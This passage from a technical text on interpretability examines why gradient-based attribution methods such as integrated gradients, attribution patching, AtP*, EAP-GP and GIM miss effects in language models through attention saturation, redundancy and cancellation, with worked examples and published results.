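Inception's score barely changes over most of the path, so most evenly spaced samples fall where it is nearly flat. With a single input this does no harm, because the slope there is close to zero. With many inputs, the output can stay constant along the path while the individual gradients are large. Suppose two pixels both go from 0 to 1, and over the second half of the path their gradients are +3 and −3. Their effects on the output cancel, but this half adds 1.5 to one pixel's attribution and −1.5 to the other's. Over thousands of pixels, such contributions can obscure those from the short stretch where the score rose.

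*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) makes two changes to reduce this noise. It multiplies each sampled gradient by dF/dα, the rate at which the output is changing at that point of the path, so flat stretches contribute nothing. It also uses a preliminary set of evenly spaced runs to measure how much the logit grows over each interval, then allocates gradient samples in proportion to that growth. In one example, 31 of 50 samples fell in the first fifth of the path, where the logit rose from 0 to 7.2.

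To measure each change's contribution, Walker and colleagues applied the changes separately to the image classifier ResNet-101. In the insertion test, they started from a blurred image and restored the highest-scoring pixels first, so a good ranking makes the class probability rise quickly. In the deletion test, they blacked out the highest-scoring pixels first, so a good ranking makes the probability fall quickly. The numbers are areas under the resulting curves.

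| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, even samples | 0.513 | 0.167 |
| Integrated gradients, moved samples | 0.532 | 0.146 |
| Weighted by dF/dα, even samples | 0.546 | 0.135 |
| Weighted by dF/dα, moved samples | 0.586 | 0.110 |

The weighting helps more than moving the samples, and combining the two works best. In tests on 5,000 images and three networks, the combination also beat integrated gradients and three other path methods in all twelve comparisons. Sundararajan and colleagues had pointed out a weakness of such tests in 2016. A partly blacked-out image looks like nothing in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone.

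With this weighting, the scores no longer add up to the change in output. Walker and colleagues state that the method keeps this property, called completeness, when the output never decreases along the path, but multiplying every term by dF/dα makes the scores sum to ∫(dF/dα)² dα. For part A between 0 and 2, this integral is 2, while the output changes by only 1. The weighted scores may still rank pixels well.

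The discarded contributions may also not all be noise. If the network at full brightness responds to two pixels in opposite directions, their gradients there reflect a real dependence at the input being studied, and the weighting removes it.

### What a non-zero path score proves

If an accurately computed path score is not zero, the feature's gradient must have been non-zero somewhere between the baseline and the input. The model's output therefore depends on the feature for at least some inputs, but changing the feature at the actual input might not change the output. In part C, c₁ and c₂ each score 0.5 from a baseline of (0, 0), yet removing either one alone has no effect.

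A more extreme case is the function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 6x₁(1 − x₁)x₂

with a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 1). When x₁ is 0 or 1, the second term vanishes and f equals x₁, whatever the value of x₂. But halfway along the path x₁ is 0.5, and there x₂ does matter. Integrated gradients gives x₂ a score of 1 and x₁ a score of 0. It assigns the entire change to an input that has no effect at either end of the path, and nothing to the input that determines the output at both ends. Completeness holds, since 1 + 0 = 1. The zero gradient for x₂ at the actual input was the more accurate guide here, because no change to x₂ alone can move the output from 1.

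Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, found something similar in an ImageNet classifier. They placed two computer-generated patches on an image of random noise. They optimised the first patch to produce a chosen class. They optimised the second to produce a different class without changing the first class's output, whether or not the first patch was present. A method that explains the first class's output should therefore give the second patch no credit. Over 1,000 such images, the second patch's share of the total credit averaged 0.835 for plain gradients, 0.534 for integrated gradients, and 0.047 for extremal perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction.

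This result doesn't show that integrated gradients was computing the wrong quantity, because the optimisation pushed the second patch's effect towards zero only for the whole patch at full strength. A half-faded patch could still have affected the first class, as x₂ does in the function above, and so could single pixels within the patch. But a reader who sees the patch highlighted would probably conclude, wrongly, that removing it would change the prediction.

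Sarpong and Commey warn against reading a score as the amount the output would change if the feature increased by one unit. Even a correct score can't be read this way for a saturated feature. Part A, for example, scores 1, but raising a from 2 to 3 doesn't change the output. The score also doesn't distinguish a saturated unit from one at a maximum, since part B scores 1 too when b goes from 0 to 1. A path score is most useful for choosing which of thousands of features with small gradients to test by intervening at the actual input.

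## Saturated attention in language models

The softmax in each attention layer of a language model can also saturate. It turns scores of any size into weights between 0 and 1, and a weight near either limit hardly changes when its score changes a little. This is a problem for circuit research because the usual shortcut multiplies a gradient by the full difference between two activations, so it can miss the effect of a large change when the gradient is near zero.

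### Queries, keys and values

A language model keeps a vector for every token and adds to it layer by layer. An attention head multiplies each of these vectors by three tables of learned weights, which gives every token a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token up to that point. The results, usually rescaled by a constant, are the attention scores. Softmax converts them into attention weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the values added together in those proportions:

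sᵢ = q·kᵢ/√d,  wᵢ = exp(sᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),  o = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

Here q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the dimension of the key vectors.

Queries and keys influence the output only through the scores. If gᵢ is the slope of the metric L with respect to the weight wᵢ, then the slope with respect to the score is

∂L/∂sᵢ = wᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ), where ḡ = Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ

Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.999 and another 0.001, and the metric's slopes with respect to these weights are 4 and 1. The weighted average ḡ is 3.997, so the slopes with respect to the two scores are only +0.003 and −0.003. Moving all the attention from the first token to the second would still lower the metric by about 3.

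The formula can also give zero when nothing has saturated. If gᵢ is the same for every token, the bracket is zero whatever the weights are, and the metric doesn't depend on which token the head attends to. You can tell this case from saturation by printing the weights and the gᵢ, since in saturation the weights are extreme and the gᵢ differ.

A tiny slope for a value vᵢ is rarely misleading. The slope contains the factor wᵢ, so it is tiny for any token that the head ignores. As long as the attention weights stay fixed, the head's output is linear in each value, so even a large change to an ignored token's value will hardly affect the output.

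### Attribution patching on a saturated weight

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching a component n as

Î(n) = (n(x_noise) − n(x_clean)) · ∂L/∂n

with the gradient taken on the clean run. Because two forward runs and one backward run cover every component, Kramár and colleagues use the estimates as a filter. They rank the components by the size of the estimate and then patch them one by one from the top. If an estimate is too high, the patch exposes the error. A component with an estimate near zero never gets its turn, which makes false negatives the more serious problem. Over many prompt pairs, they average the absolute values of the estimates, so that a positive effect on one pair can't cancel a negative one on another.

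The estimate is the product of an activation difference and a gradient, so it is zero if either one is zero. Two prompts that differ only from the tenth token onwards give identical activations at the first nine, so every component there scores zero regardless of its gradient. This zero comes from the choice of prompts, and it's worth checking for before looking at the gradient.

Saturation affects the other factor. For example, a head might divide its attention between two tokens. The second token's score is 0 on both prompts, while the first token's score is 8 on the clean prompt and −2 on the other.

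| Score | Attention weight | Slope of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |

The score falls by 10, so the slope at 8 predicts a change of about −0.003 in the weight. The true change is −0.88, more than 250 times as large.

The gradient on the other prompt overestimates the change. The slope at −2 predicts that the weight will rise by 1.05, which would take it above 1, while the true rise is 0.88. The estimate is still large enough to flag the component. Computing the gradient on both prompts takes only one more backward pass, but it doesn't help if both ends are flat. When the score goes from 8 to −8, the gradient at either end predicts a change of 0.005, while the true change is almost 1.

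### How far a score must move

Raising one attention score by Δ while the others stay fixed multiplies the odds w/(1 − w) of its weight w by exp(Δ). A small weight therefore reaches one half when its score rises by ln((1 − w)/w), which is close to ln(1/w). This threshold is about 4.6 for a weight of 0.01, 6.9 for 0.001 and 9.2 for 0.0001. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) derives the threshold and connects it to the saturation that makes attribution patching miss components. Similarly, a weight near 1 falls to one half when its score drops by ln(w/(1 − w)), which is close to ln(1/(1 − w)).

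Most of the rise in attention weight comes late, so a weight of 0.0001 whose score has gone up by 4.6, half the required increase, is still only 0.01. You can test a suspicious zero gradient quickly by comparing the change the patch would make to the score with ln(1/w), where w is the current weight. If the change is well below this threshold, attention to that token stays low and the small gradient is a fair guide, but the gradient is no use if the change is near or above the threshold.

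Long prompts make small weights common even without extreme scores. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens gives each a weight of 0.001, so the slope for each is also about 0.001.

Even if a patch leaves attention unchanged, another change of the same size might alter it. The score depends on a token's state only along one direction, a, and the difference Δ between the two prompts' states may be perpendicular to a. Copying all of Δ then leaves the score unchanged. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that copying only the part of Δ along a direction halfway between a and Δ changes the score by up to half the product of their lengths. If that product is 20, the score can rise by 10, which raises an attention weight of 0.001 to 0.96. They found that interventions trained to produce a large effect do use attention in this way. A zero from patching with natural activations is therefore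 evidence about what the model does on those prompts, which is usually the question, but weaker evidence about what someone could make it do by editing its activations.

### Recomputing the softmax

AtP*, the improved version of attribution patching from Kramár and colleagues, stops using the gradient where it's least reliable. For a patched query or key, it computes the new attention weights exactly, subtracts the old ones and multiplies the difference by the metric's slope with respect to the weights:

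Î(n) = Σᵢ (wᵢ after the patch − wᵢ before) × ∂L/∂wᵢ

The corrected version still uses a linear approximation for everything after the attention weights. In the example above, if the metric has a slope of 3 for the first token's weight and 0 for the second's, ordinary attribution patching gives −0.01 and the corrected version gives −2.64.

Queries are the easy case because each one belongs to one token and determines one set of weights. Combining all the queries from the second prompt with all the keys from the clean prompt therefore gives every patched set of weights at once, using about as much computation as the attention step of a normal run.

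A key is harder to correct than a query because every later token attends to it. Recomputing all the weights separately for each key would take a number of operations proportional to the cube of the prompt length. A faster method uses the fact that changing one score leaves the other weights in the same proportions to one another. Suppose the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and patching the first key lowers its weight to 0.4. The other two must now add up to 0.6 instead of 0.3, so they double to 0.4 and 0.2. The method therefore computes only the patched token's new weight from its score and rescales the others. This makes the number of operations proportional to the square of the prompt length, as in ordinary attention. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward runs.

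Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Their metric was the negative log-probability of the clean prompt's next token. In one test, the clean prompt had two lines, "City: Barcelona" and "Country:", and the replacement activations came from the same prompt with Beijing as the city. They patched every query, key, value and head output in Pythia-12B at every token position, then compared the resulting ranking of components with the one estimated by attribution patching. Attribution patching ranked many important components far too low, mostly queries and keys. Patching many of these substantially changed an attention weight, which is what saturation would produce.

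Recomputing the softmax removed much of this error. On the Barcelona prompt, it produced most of the improvement, and GradDrop, AtP*'s remedy for effects that cancel, produced a smaller part. Kramár and colleagues report the gain as curves of how many forward runs it takes to find and confirm the most important components, rather than as a single percentage. Attribution patching already performed much better than the alternatives that don't use gradients, and the correction improved it further. The missed components were also a small minority, and finding 90% of the important components was much easier than finding all of them.

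AtP* worked fairly well on a pair of unrelated passages of text, where the patch changes far more than one fact. It did noticeably worse on a name-completion task when the researchers reversed the direction of patching, running the model on the altered prompt and patching in clean activations. They have no satisfactory explanation for this. They tested only rankings, so an AtP* estimate isn't necessarily close to the true size of an effect.

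The correction covers only the first softmax after the patched query or key. A later unit or attention weight can also saturate, and the estimate still uses its local slope. For neurons, Kramár and colleagues reduce the problem by treating the activation after the fixed function as the component. This avoids using the function's slope, which could be flat at the summed input, because the activation feeds into the next layer by plain multiplication.

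Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the whole state of a token at thousands of places in six models of up to a billion parameters, then repeated the patches while holding all later attention weights at their original values. The patches kept 90% of their summed effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on changes in those weights. This is reassuring for gradients of whole states, but it doesn't apply to queries and keys, which affect the output only by changing attention weights.

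### A bound on the effects still missed

Even AtP* can miss components, and patching each of the rest individually would take the computation it is meant to save. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of them, including each component independently with a small probability p (they tried 0.01 and 0.03). For each component, they take the average effect of the subsets that contain it and subtract the average effect of those that don't. If effects are roughly additive, the difference estimates the component's individual effect. Each run provides evidence about every component, so the number of runs doesn't have to grow with the number of components.

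Kramár and colleagues then use these estimates to compute an upper bound on the effect of any component outside the top of the ranking, at confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9%. For a threshold θ, a statistical test assumes that at least one of these components has an effect of at least θ. To reject this assumption, the data must rule out such an effect for every one of them, so the result depends on the most uncertain component. The upper bound is the smallest θ that the test rejects.

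The AtP* paper shows the bound for components outside the method's top 1,024 in two settings. In one, a fairly large effect remained, and the bound settled near its true size reasonably early. In the other, no large effect remained, and the bound kept falling as more samples were added. The test takes less compute per prompt when it covers many prompts, since every sample can use a different one.

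The bound applies to components patched alone, and it depends on effects being roughly additive. In part C of the six-input function, for example, removing c₁ changes the output only if c₂ is removed too. With p = 0.03, a subset that contains c₁ also contains c₂ only 3% of the time, so the estimated effect of c₁ is −0.03. A low bound is therefore good evidence that AtP* didn't overlook a large saturated effect, but weak evidence against redundancy.

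### Scoring connections

A circuit consists of connections as well as components, and the gradient method extends to both. Each component in a language model reads the sum of what earlier components have written. Patching the connection from u to v changes u's contribution only in the copy of this sum that v reads. Syed and colleagues estimate the effect with edge attribution patching (EAP), whose score for the connection is

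(x′ᵤ − xᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

where xᵤ and x′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and the altered prompt. The first factor depends only on u and the second only on v, so the same two forward runs and one backward run supply everything. Keeping the connections with the largest absolute scores gives a proposed circuit.

Syed and colleagues compared these circuits with ones that researchers had worked out by hand for three tasks. Overall, EAP matched the hand-derived circuits better than ACDC did, an earlier algorithm that patches connections one at a time. But in a small model that completes Python docstrings, EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and were on average about twice as large as those effects. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the connections with the worst errors from one activation to the other, the metric rose steeply at first and then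 levelled off, so the estimate from the initial slope was too large, the opposite of the error in a saturated head. Running ACDC on the connections that EAP had kept gave better circuits than EAP alone.

Saturation is harder to correct for connections than for components. A query receives contributions from every earlier component, and each contribution changes the scores differently, so the softmax has to be calculated separately for each connection. According to Kramár and colleagues' formula, with the dimensions of GPT-2 small (vectors of 768 numbers and keys of 64), the correction multiplies the computation for connections into queries and keys by about 10 on a 20-token prompt and by about 107 on a 1,024-token prompt.

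### Averaging gradients between the two prompts

Another remedy is to apply integrated gradients to connections. EAP-IG does this by replacing the single gradient in EAP with an average over k points on the straight line between the clean and the altered activations. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) credits the method to Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov. For the score that falls from 8 to −2, averaging the slopes at the midpoints of five equal steps (7, 5, 3, 1 and −1) predicts a change of −0.89, close to the true −0.88.

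Sampling the gradient at even one well-chosen point can improve the estimate. The slope at 3, the halfway point, predicts a change of −0.45, which is half the true value, while the slope at the starting point predicts only a tiny fraction of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared gradients at the original state with gradients halfway to the replacement, and the halfway gradient gave the better estimate at most of the places they patched inside the networks.

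Zhang and colleagues argue that the straight line has its own saturation problem. They followed one connection in GPT-2 small on a task like the Mary and John sentences, using five steps. The gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the line and varied only in between. A score that goes from 8 to −8 would show the same pattern, since the first and last fifths of that path each account for less than 1% of the change in the attention weight.

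These flat stretches use up two of the five samples, but it is less clear that they make the result wrong in any other way. Taking more steps, or concentrating them in the middle, would fix the sampling problem without changing the path. An example with one connection also can't show how common the pattern is.

### Bending the path

EAP-GP (edge attribution patching with GradPath) chooses its path as it goes. Starting from the clean activation, it measures the squared distance between the model's current output and its output with the altered activation. It then moves the activation in the direction that reduces this distance fastest:

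γⱼ₊₁ = γⱼ − g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of ‖G(γⱼ) − G(x′ᵤ)‖²

G is the model's output, and γⱼ is the activation after j steps. After k steps, the method averages the metric's gradient over the points it has visited and multiplies this average by the straight-line difference between the two activations.

Dividing by the length of g lets the path leave a region where the gradient is tiny. It doesn't help when the gradient is exactly zero, because 0/0 gives no direction. The method could not take its first step in part A of the six-function example, where the ReLU is off. A saturated softmax normally still has a small slope, unless rounding has made it zero.

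With the bent path, the scores also lose completeness, meaning they no longer add up to the change in the metric, though they may still rank connections well. An integral along a curve multiplies each gradient by the movement at that point, but EAP-GP multiplies the average gradient by the direct distance from start to finish. The formula also doesn't guarantee that the path ends at the altered activation.

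To judge the rankings, Zhang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring connections as a circuit and gave all the others their values from the altered prompt. Their faithfulness score is 100% if the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0% if it does no better than the full model on the altered prompt. The six tasks were to name an indirect object, make a verb agree with its subject, continue a sentence about a profession with "he" or "she", name the country of a capital, name the category some things belong to, and complete a contract's end year with a year later than its start. The table gives the scores with about 2.5% of connections kept.

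| Task | EAP, GPT-2 small | EAP-IG, GPT-2 small | EAP-GP, GPT-2 small | EAP-IG, GPT-2 XL | EAP-GP, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 56.9% | 62.5% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.0% |
| Verb agreement | 75.9% | 84.6% | 96.1% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Gender bias | 90.1% | 91.0% | 91.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Capital and country | 60.5% | 91.6% | 93.7% | 89.3% | 92.4% |
| Category | 45.6% | 55.6% | 67.2% | 88.7% | 93.6% |
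| Later year | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 99.1% |

The headline gain of "up to 17.7%" is the percentage-point difference between EAP-GP and EAP-IG on the first task in GPT-2 small. The paper's detailed results include a larger gain of 22.8 points, on verb agreement with only 1% of connections kept. In GPT-2 small, however, EAP-IG scored higher in 8 of the 42 combinations of task and circuit size, usually by a small margin. On the later-year task, the paper has two sets of figures for the same circuit size, and EAP-GP is ahead in one and behind in the other.

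GPT-2 medium gave similar results overall. In GPT-2 XL, the advantage never exceeded 2.6 points on the indirect-object task, but it reached 14.2 points on the category task for the smallest circuits. Part of the convergence may come from circuit size. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections and GPT-2 XL has 2,235,025, so a circuit with 2.5% of the connections has about 800 in GPT-2 small and over 50,000 in GPT-2 XL. The larger circuit can still perform well with more mistakes in the ranking.

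EAP-GP probably does find better circuits on some of these tasks, but I doubt that the results show why. Both path methods used five steps, but EAP-GP took almost five times as long, and in that time EAP-IG could have used more than 20 steps. A comparison at equal running time would show whether the bent path matters or whether the straight one had too few samples. EAP-GP's circuits also sometimes got worse with more than five steps, which is a little worrying because more samples should make a path average more accurate. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unstable gradients near the altered activation, and note that choosing connections by absolute score can also bring in ones that harm performance.

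### Where paths cost too much

On the indirect-object task, EAP took 12.6 seconds, EAP-IG took 49.7 and EAP-GP took 232.5 on one GPU. The ratios were nearly the same on the later-year task. The largest model in these experiments has 1.5 billion parameters, an eighth the size of Pythia-12B.

For a single component, a path takes too much computation at any size, since five steps need five forward and five backward runs to approximate what one patching run gives exactly. A path saves computation only when many components share it, which means moving many activations together. Each component's score is then its share of a joint change, which can differ from the effect of patching that component alone.

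Analyzing connections takes extra computation, because their number grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Kramár and colleagues calculate that in Pythia-2.8B, combining the activation differences with the gradients for every pair of components takes more computation than obtaining those differences and gradients, even if each layer's neurons count as one component. The gap is far wider when neurons are counted individually.

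Recomputing the softmax is therefore the better first step for queries and keys in a large model. Doing this for all of them together takes less compute than two extra forward passes. Computing gradients at a few steps along a straight path is more useful when the flat region could be anywhere between the component and the output.

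## Zeros caused by redundancy and cancellation

Removing a component can leave the output unchanged even if the component contributes to it. Another component may carry the same information or compensate for the removal, or the component's contribution may reach the output along two paths with opposite signs and cancel. The corrections for saturation don't help in these cases because they assume that removing the component would change the output. They approximate activation patching more closely than the gradient does, but exact patching can also return zero here.

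### Two tokens with the same information

The softmax in an attention head can produce such a zero by itself. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If you remove the first token's score, the softmax moves its weight to the second token, which has the same value, and the output stays at 1. Removing only the second score doesn't change the output either. They call this effect attention self-repair. If you remove both scores, the attention moves to the third token and the output drops to 0.

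The gradient is zero for the same reason. The earlier formula for a score's slope is wⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ), where gⱼ is the metric's slope with respect to the weight wⱼ and ḡ is the weighted average of these slopes. The weights sum to one, so this equals a comparison of token j with each of the others:

∂L/∂sⱼ = wⱼ Σₖ wₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

If the metric is the head's output, the slopes in the example equal the values, 1, 1 and 0. For the first token, the comparison with the second gives 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0, and the comparison with the third gives 0 × (1 − 0) = 0. The first two tokens' weights are not saturated, because both are 0.5, where a weight responds fastest to its score.

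A real softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0. With scores of 4, 4 and 0, the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. Removing either of the first two tokens lowers the output by only 0.009, but removing both lowers it by 0.991. AtP*'s recomputed softmax would also give 0.009 for each, because that is the true effect of removing one. Adding the two gradients still gives far less than 0.991, since each is only 0.0045. They are this small because the two tokens together hold 99% of the attention, so the pair is saturated.

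To find such cases in real language models, Edin and colleagues started from the 1% of attention weights with the largest product of weight and slope. They counted a case when at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal slopes (a standard deviation below a tenth of their mean). Every input contained such cases, and the average per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. These counts are hard to interpret without the total number of sets of attention weights, because a model computes one set for every head at every token.

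They then removed the two largest scores in each case, first separately and then together. In Llama-3.2 1B, on a fact-checking dataset, removing both together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. They had selected the cases where the formula predicts this, so the test confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how much of the model's attention it affects.

### GIM's three changes to backpropagation

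Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the model's forward run alone and changes the backward pass in three places:

- **Softmax.** GIM divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2, recomputes the weights and uses these flatter weights for the gradient. With scores of 4, 4 and 0, the weights become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the formula gives 0.030 for the first score instead of 0.0045.
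- **Normalisation.** Language models repeatedly rescale each token's vector to a standard size. GIM treats the scaling factor as a constant.
- **Products.** A query and a key can both depend on the same earlier activation, and the gradient then counts that activation's effect twice. If the activation is 3 and the weights are 4 and 5, the product is 12 × 15 = 180, but the gradient predicts that setting the activation to 0 will lower it by 360. GIM halves the gradient at such products. This corrects an overestimate, not a false zero.

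Edin and colleagues say they found the temperature change by trying techniques and keeping those that best matched joint ablation. They chose a temperature of 2 from results for one model on two datasets, and much higher temperatures made the scores worse. They also call the method naive, because it assumes a perturbation always affects all the interacting scores.

On a public benchmark for finding circuits, GIM did very well by one measure and no better than existing methods by another. The first measure averages a circuit's performance over many circuit sizes, with 1 meaning that it performs as well as the full model. GIM averaged 2.13, the best version of EAP-IG 1.56 and EAP 0.93, and GIM beat EAP-IG in all eleven combinations of model and task. But an average above 2 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, because they leave out components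 that work against it. The second measure is the distance from the full model's performance, on which GIM and EAP-IG tied at 0.07 and EAP scored 0.08. Edin and colleagues object that this measure penalises a method for correctly finding components with negative effects. Still, it is closer to what a researcher wants from a circuit meant to explain the model's actual behaviour.

The benchmark also provides little evidence about attention self-repair. In a separate test on input tokens, Edin and colleagues left out one change at a time and measured how far the output fell as they removed the highest-ranked tokens. For Gemma-2 2B on yes/no questions, the score was 0.59 with all three changes, 0.53 without the temperature, 0.37 without the frozen normalisation and 0.09 without the halved products. The temperature also made the smallest difference in most other combinations of model and task.

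### Backup heads and rescaling

Components in later layers can also compensate for a missing one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, credit the discovery to Wang and colleagues, who studied sentences like the one about Mary and John. Heads called name movers copy the right name to the output, and backup name movers in later layers do so when the name movers are gone. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads also copy names on ordinary text, and that they start copying names on the original task when they receive the input that the name movers normally read. This suggests that they are ordinary name movers that stay inactive once an earlier head has copied the name.

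In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured compensation in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer than it had in the intact model. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, later components together made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit. The model compensated even though it had been trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suggested as the reason models learn backups.

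Rushing and Nanda measure how much a model compensates for the removal of a single head by comparing the resulting drop in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect, which is the amount the head itself adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up 0.3. On a million tokens of ordinary text, Pythia-1B showed some compensation for many heads in later layers. In a smaller Pythia model, where they plotted individual tokens, the amount varied widely even for the same head, and sometimes the logit rose after the head was removed.

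Part of this compensation involves no other head or neuron. The final normalisation divides the token's vector by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the new factor S′ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows. The change in the logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head adds 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30 and the lost contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's effect.

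Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this figure as rough because they looked only at the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, and had to cap extreme percentages at 0 and 100. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when the head's output was replaced with output from other text, and on all of them when it was replaced with zero. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed, since some apparent self-repair may only reflect the unusual state the ablation creates.

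### Direct and indirect effects

A component's total effect is the change in the output when the component changes and everything after it recomputes, which is what activation patching measures. The direct effect is the change in the output when the component changes but everything else keeps its old value. The indirect effect is the change in the output when the component keeps its old value but the later components take the values they would have after the change. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear network, and roughly so in a language model.

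McGrath and colleagues use two small functions to show how a component can have a large direct effect but a total effect of zero. In both, the output is x + f, where x equals the input u and f is a later component. In the first function, f = −x, so the later component erases x. In the second, f is a backup that is 0 when x is present and u when x is removed. The formula f = u − x matches both values and has a well-defined slope. In both functions, the direct path then has a slope of +1 and the path through f has a slope of −1.

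| | Erasure, f = −x | Backup, f = u − x |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the intact network | 0 | u |
| Remove x | no change | no change |
| Remove x and hold f at its old value | falls by u | falls by u |
| Remove both x and f | no change | falls by u |

In both cases, holding f fixed shows that x contributes to the output. Removing x and f together distinguishes the two cases, because this changes the output only if f is a backup. Parts C and E of the six-input function differ in the same way, except that removing either input in C doesn't change the other.

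Real models contain both patterns. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers (the layers of neurons between attention layers) often lowered the logit of the most likely token, and lowered it less when they removed the attention layer that had raised it. Rushing and Nanda found the same behaviour in small groups of neurons. If a head adds x to a logit and later neurons subtract 0.7x in response, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3x.

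Layers also oppose one another in intact networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to each token's vector, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the contributions of neighbouring layers typically had a cosine similarity between −0.15 and −0.3. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution made the next layer adjust its correction to match.

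If two contributions have the same length and a cosine similarity of −0.2, the second removes only 20% of the first, far too little to produce a zero. But Patrawala and colleagues also found a set of directions in which the next layer completely reverses a contribution. A component that writes in one of these directions could have almost no total effect through those two paths, even though the next layer reads what it wrote.

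### GradDrop

If the direct and indirect effects cancel exactly, attribution patching correctly gives zero for the total effect. If they cancel only partly, a small percentage error in one of them can be as large as the total. Suppose the direct effect is 12.2 and the indirect effect is −11.2, so the total is 1. If the local gradient gives an indirect effect of −12.1, which is 8% too large in magnitude, the estimated total falls to 0.1.

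GradDrop, the second correction in AtP*, removes one layer's contribution from the backward pass at a time. Of all the routes that the gradient sums over, dropping layer ℓ removes those that pass through it. Kramár and colleagues repeat this for each of the model's L layers and combine the estimates as

1/(L − 1) × Σ |Î_ℓ|

where Î_ℓ is the attribution patching estimate with layer ℓ dropped. They divide by L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero.

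Suppose one later layer of a ten-layer model carries the whole indirect effect in the example. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 12.2, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping each of the other eight gives 0.1. The combined estimate is 13.0/9, or about 1.4, which is enough to put the component back on the list for exact patching. The score would be lower in a deeper model, because the large term would be averaged with more small ones.

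GradDrop needs L extra backward passes, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results, but no extra forward passes. Kramár and colleagues found it most useful for a single pair of prompts. Whether the effects cancel depends on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts recovers many of the missed components without GradDrop. They recommend plain attribution patching for neuron effects averaged over many prompts.

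Their evidence that cancellation caused the errors is the ratio of the direct effect to the total effect. For the three most seriously underestimated neurons that GradDrop corrected on the Barcelona prompt, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation well, but the third neuron has no direct effect that could cancel anything. Two indirect paths may have cancelled each other instead. GradDrop can also reveal this kind of cancellation, but the ratio can't show whether it happened.

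### Choosing what to remove together

Redundancy can be detected by ablating components together, and cancellation by holding a path fixed, but there are too many groups of components and too many paths to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. The 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B form more than 10¹⁸ pairs. If each layer counts as one step, a component with 20 layers after it has 2²⁰ paths to the output, or about a million.

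More accurate measurements of single components don't reduce this number. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error on its GPT-2 test, so patching a few components exactly can correct much of the error. But attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each component alone, which is zero for both members of a redundant pair.

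It is more practical to choose the combinations from what the model does:

- Within an attention head, look for tokens with substantial weights and similar slopes gⱼ. One forward and one backward pass supply both numbers, and the candidates can then be removed together.
- For backups in later layers, remove the component and compare every later component's direct effect before and after, as McGrath and colleagues did. Then remove the component together with those whose contributions grew.
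- For cancellation, change the component while holding one later layer at its old output, and repeat for each later layer. This takes one run per layer.

The second method misses pairs like c₁ and c₂ in part C, where the partner's contribution stays the same and a later unit makes either one sufficient. It also has to be repeated on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each token, and no neuron was on the list for more than 16% of tokens.

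Joint ablation is evidence of redundancy only if its effect is larger than the sum of the effects of ablating each component separately, because one component may cause all of a large joint effect. Even then, removing many components at once puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so the group should be small and the replacement values should come from real text.

### Whether a redundant component is important

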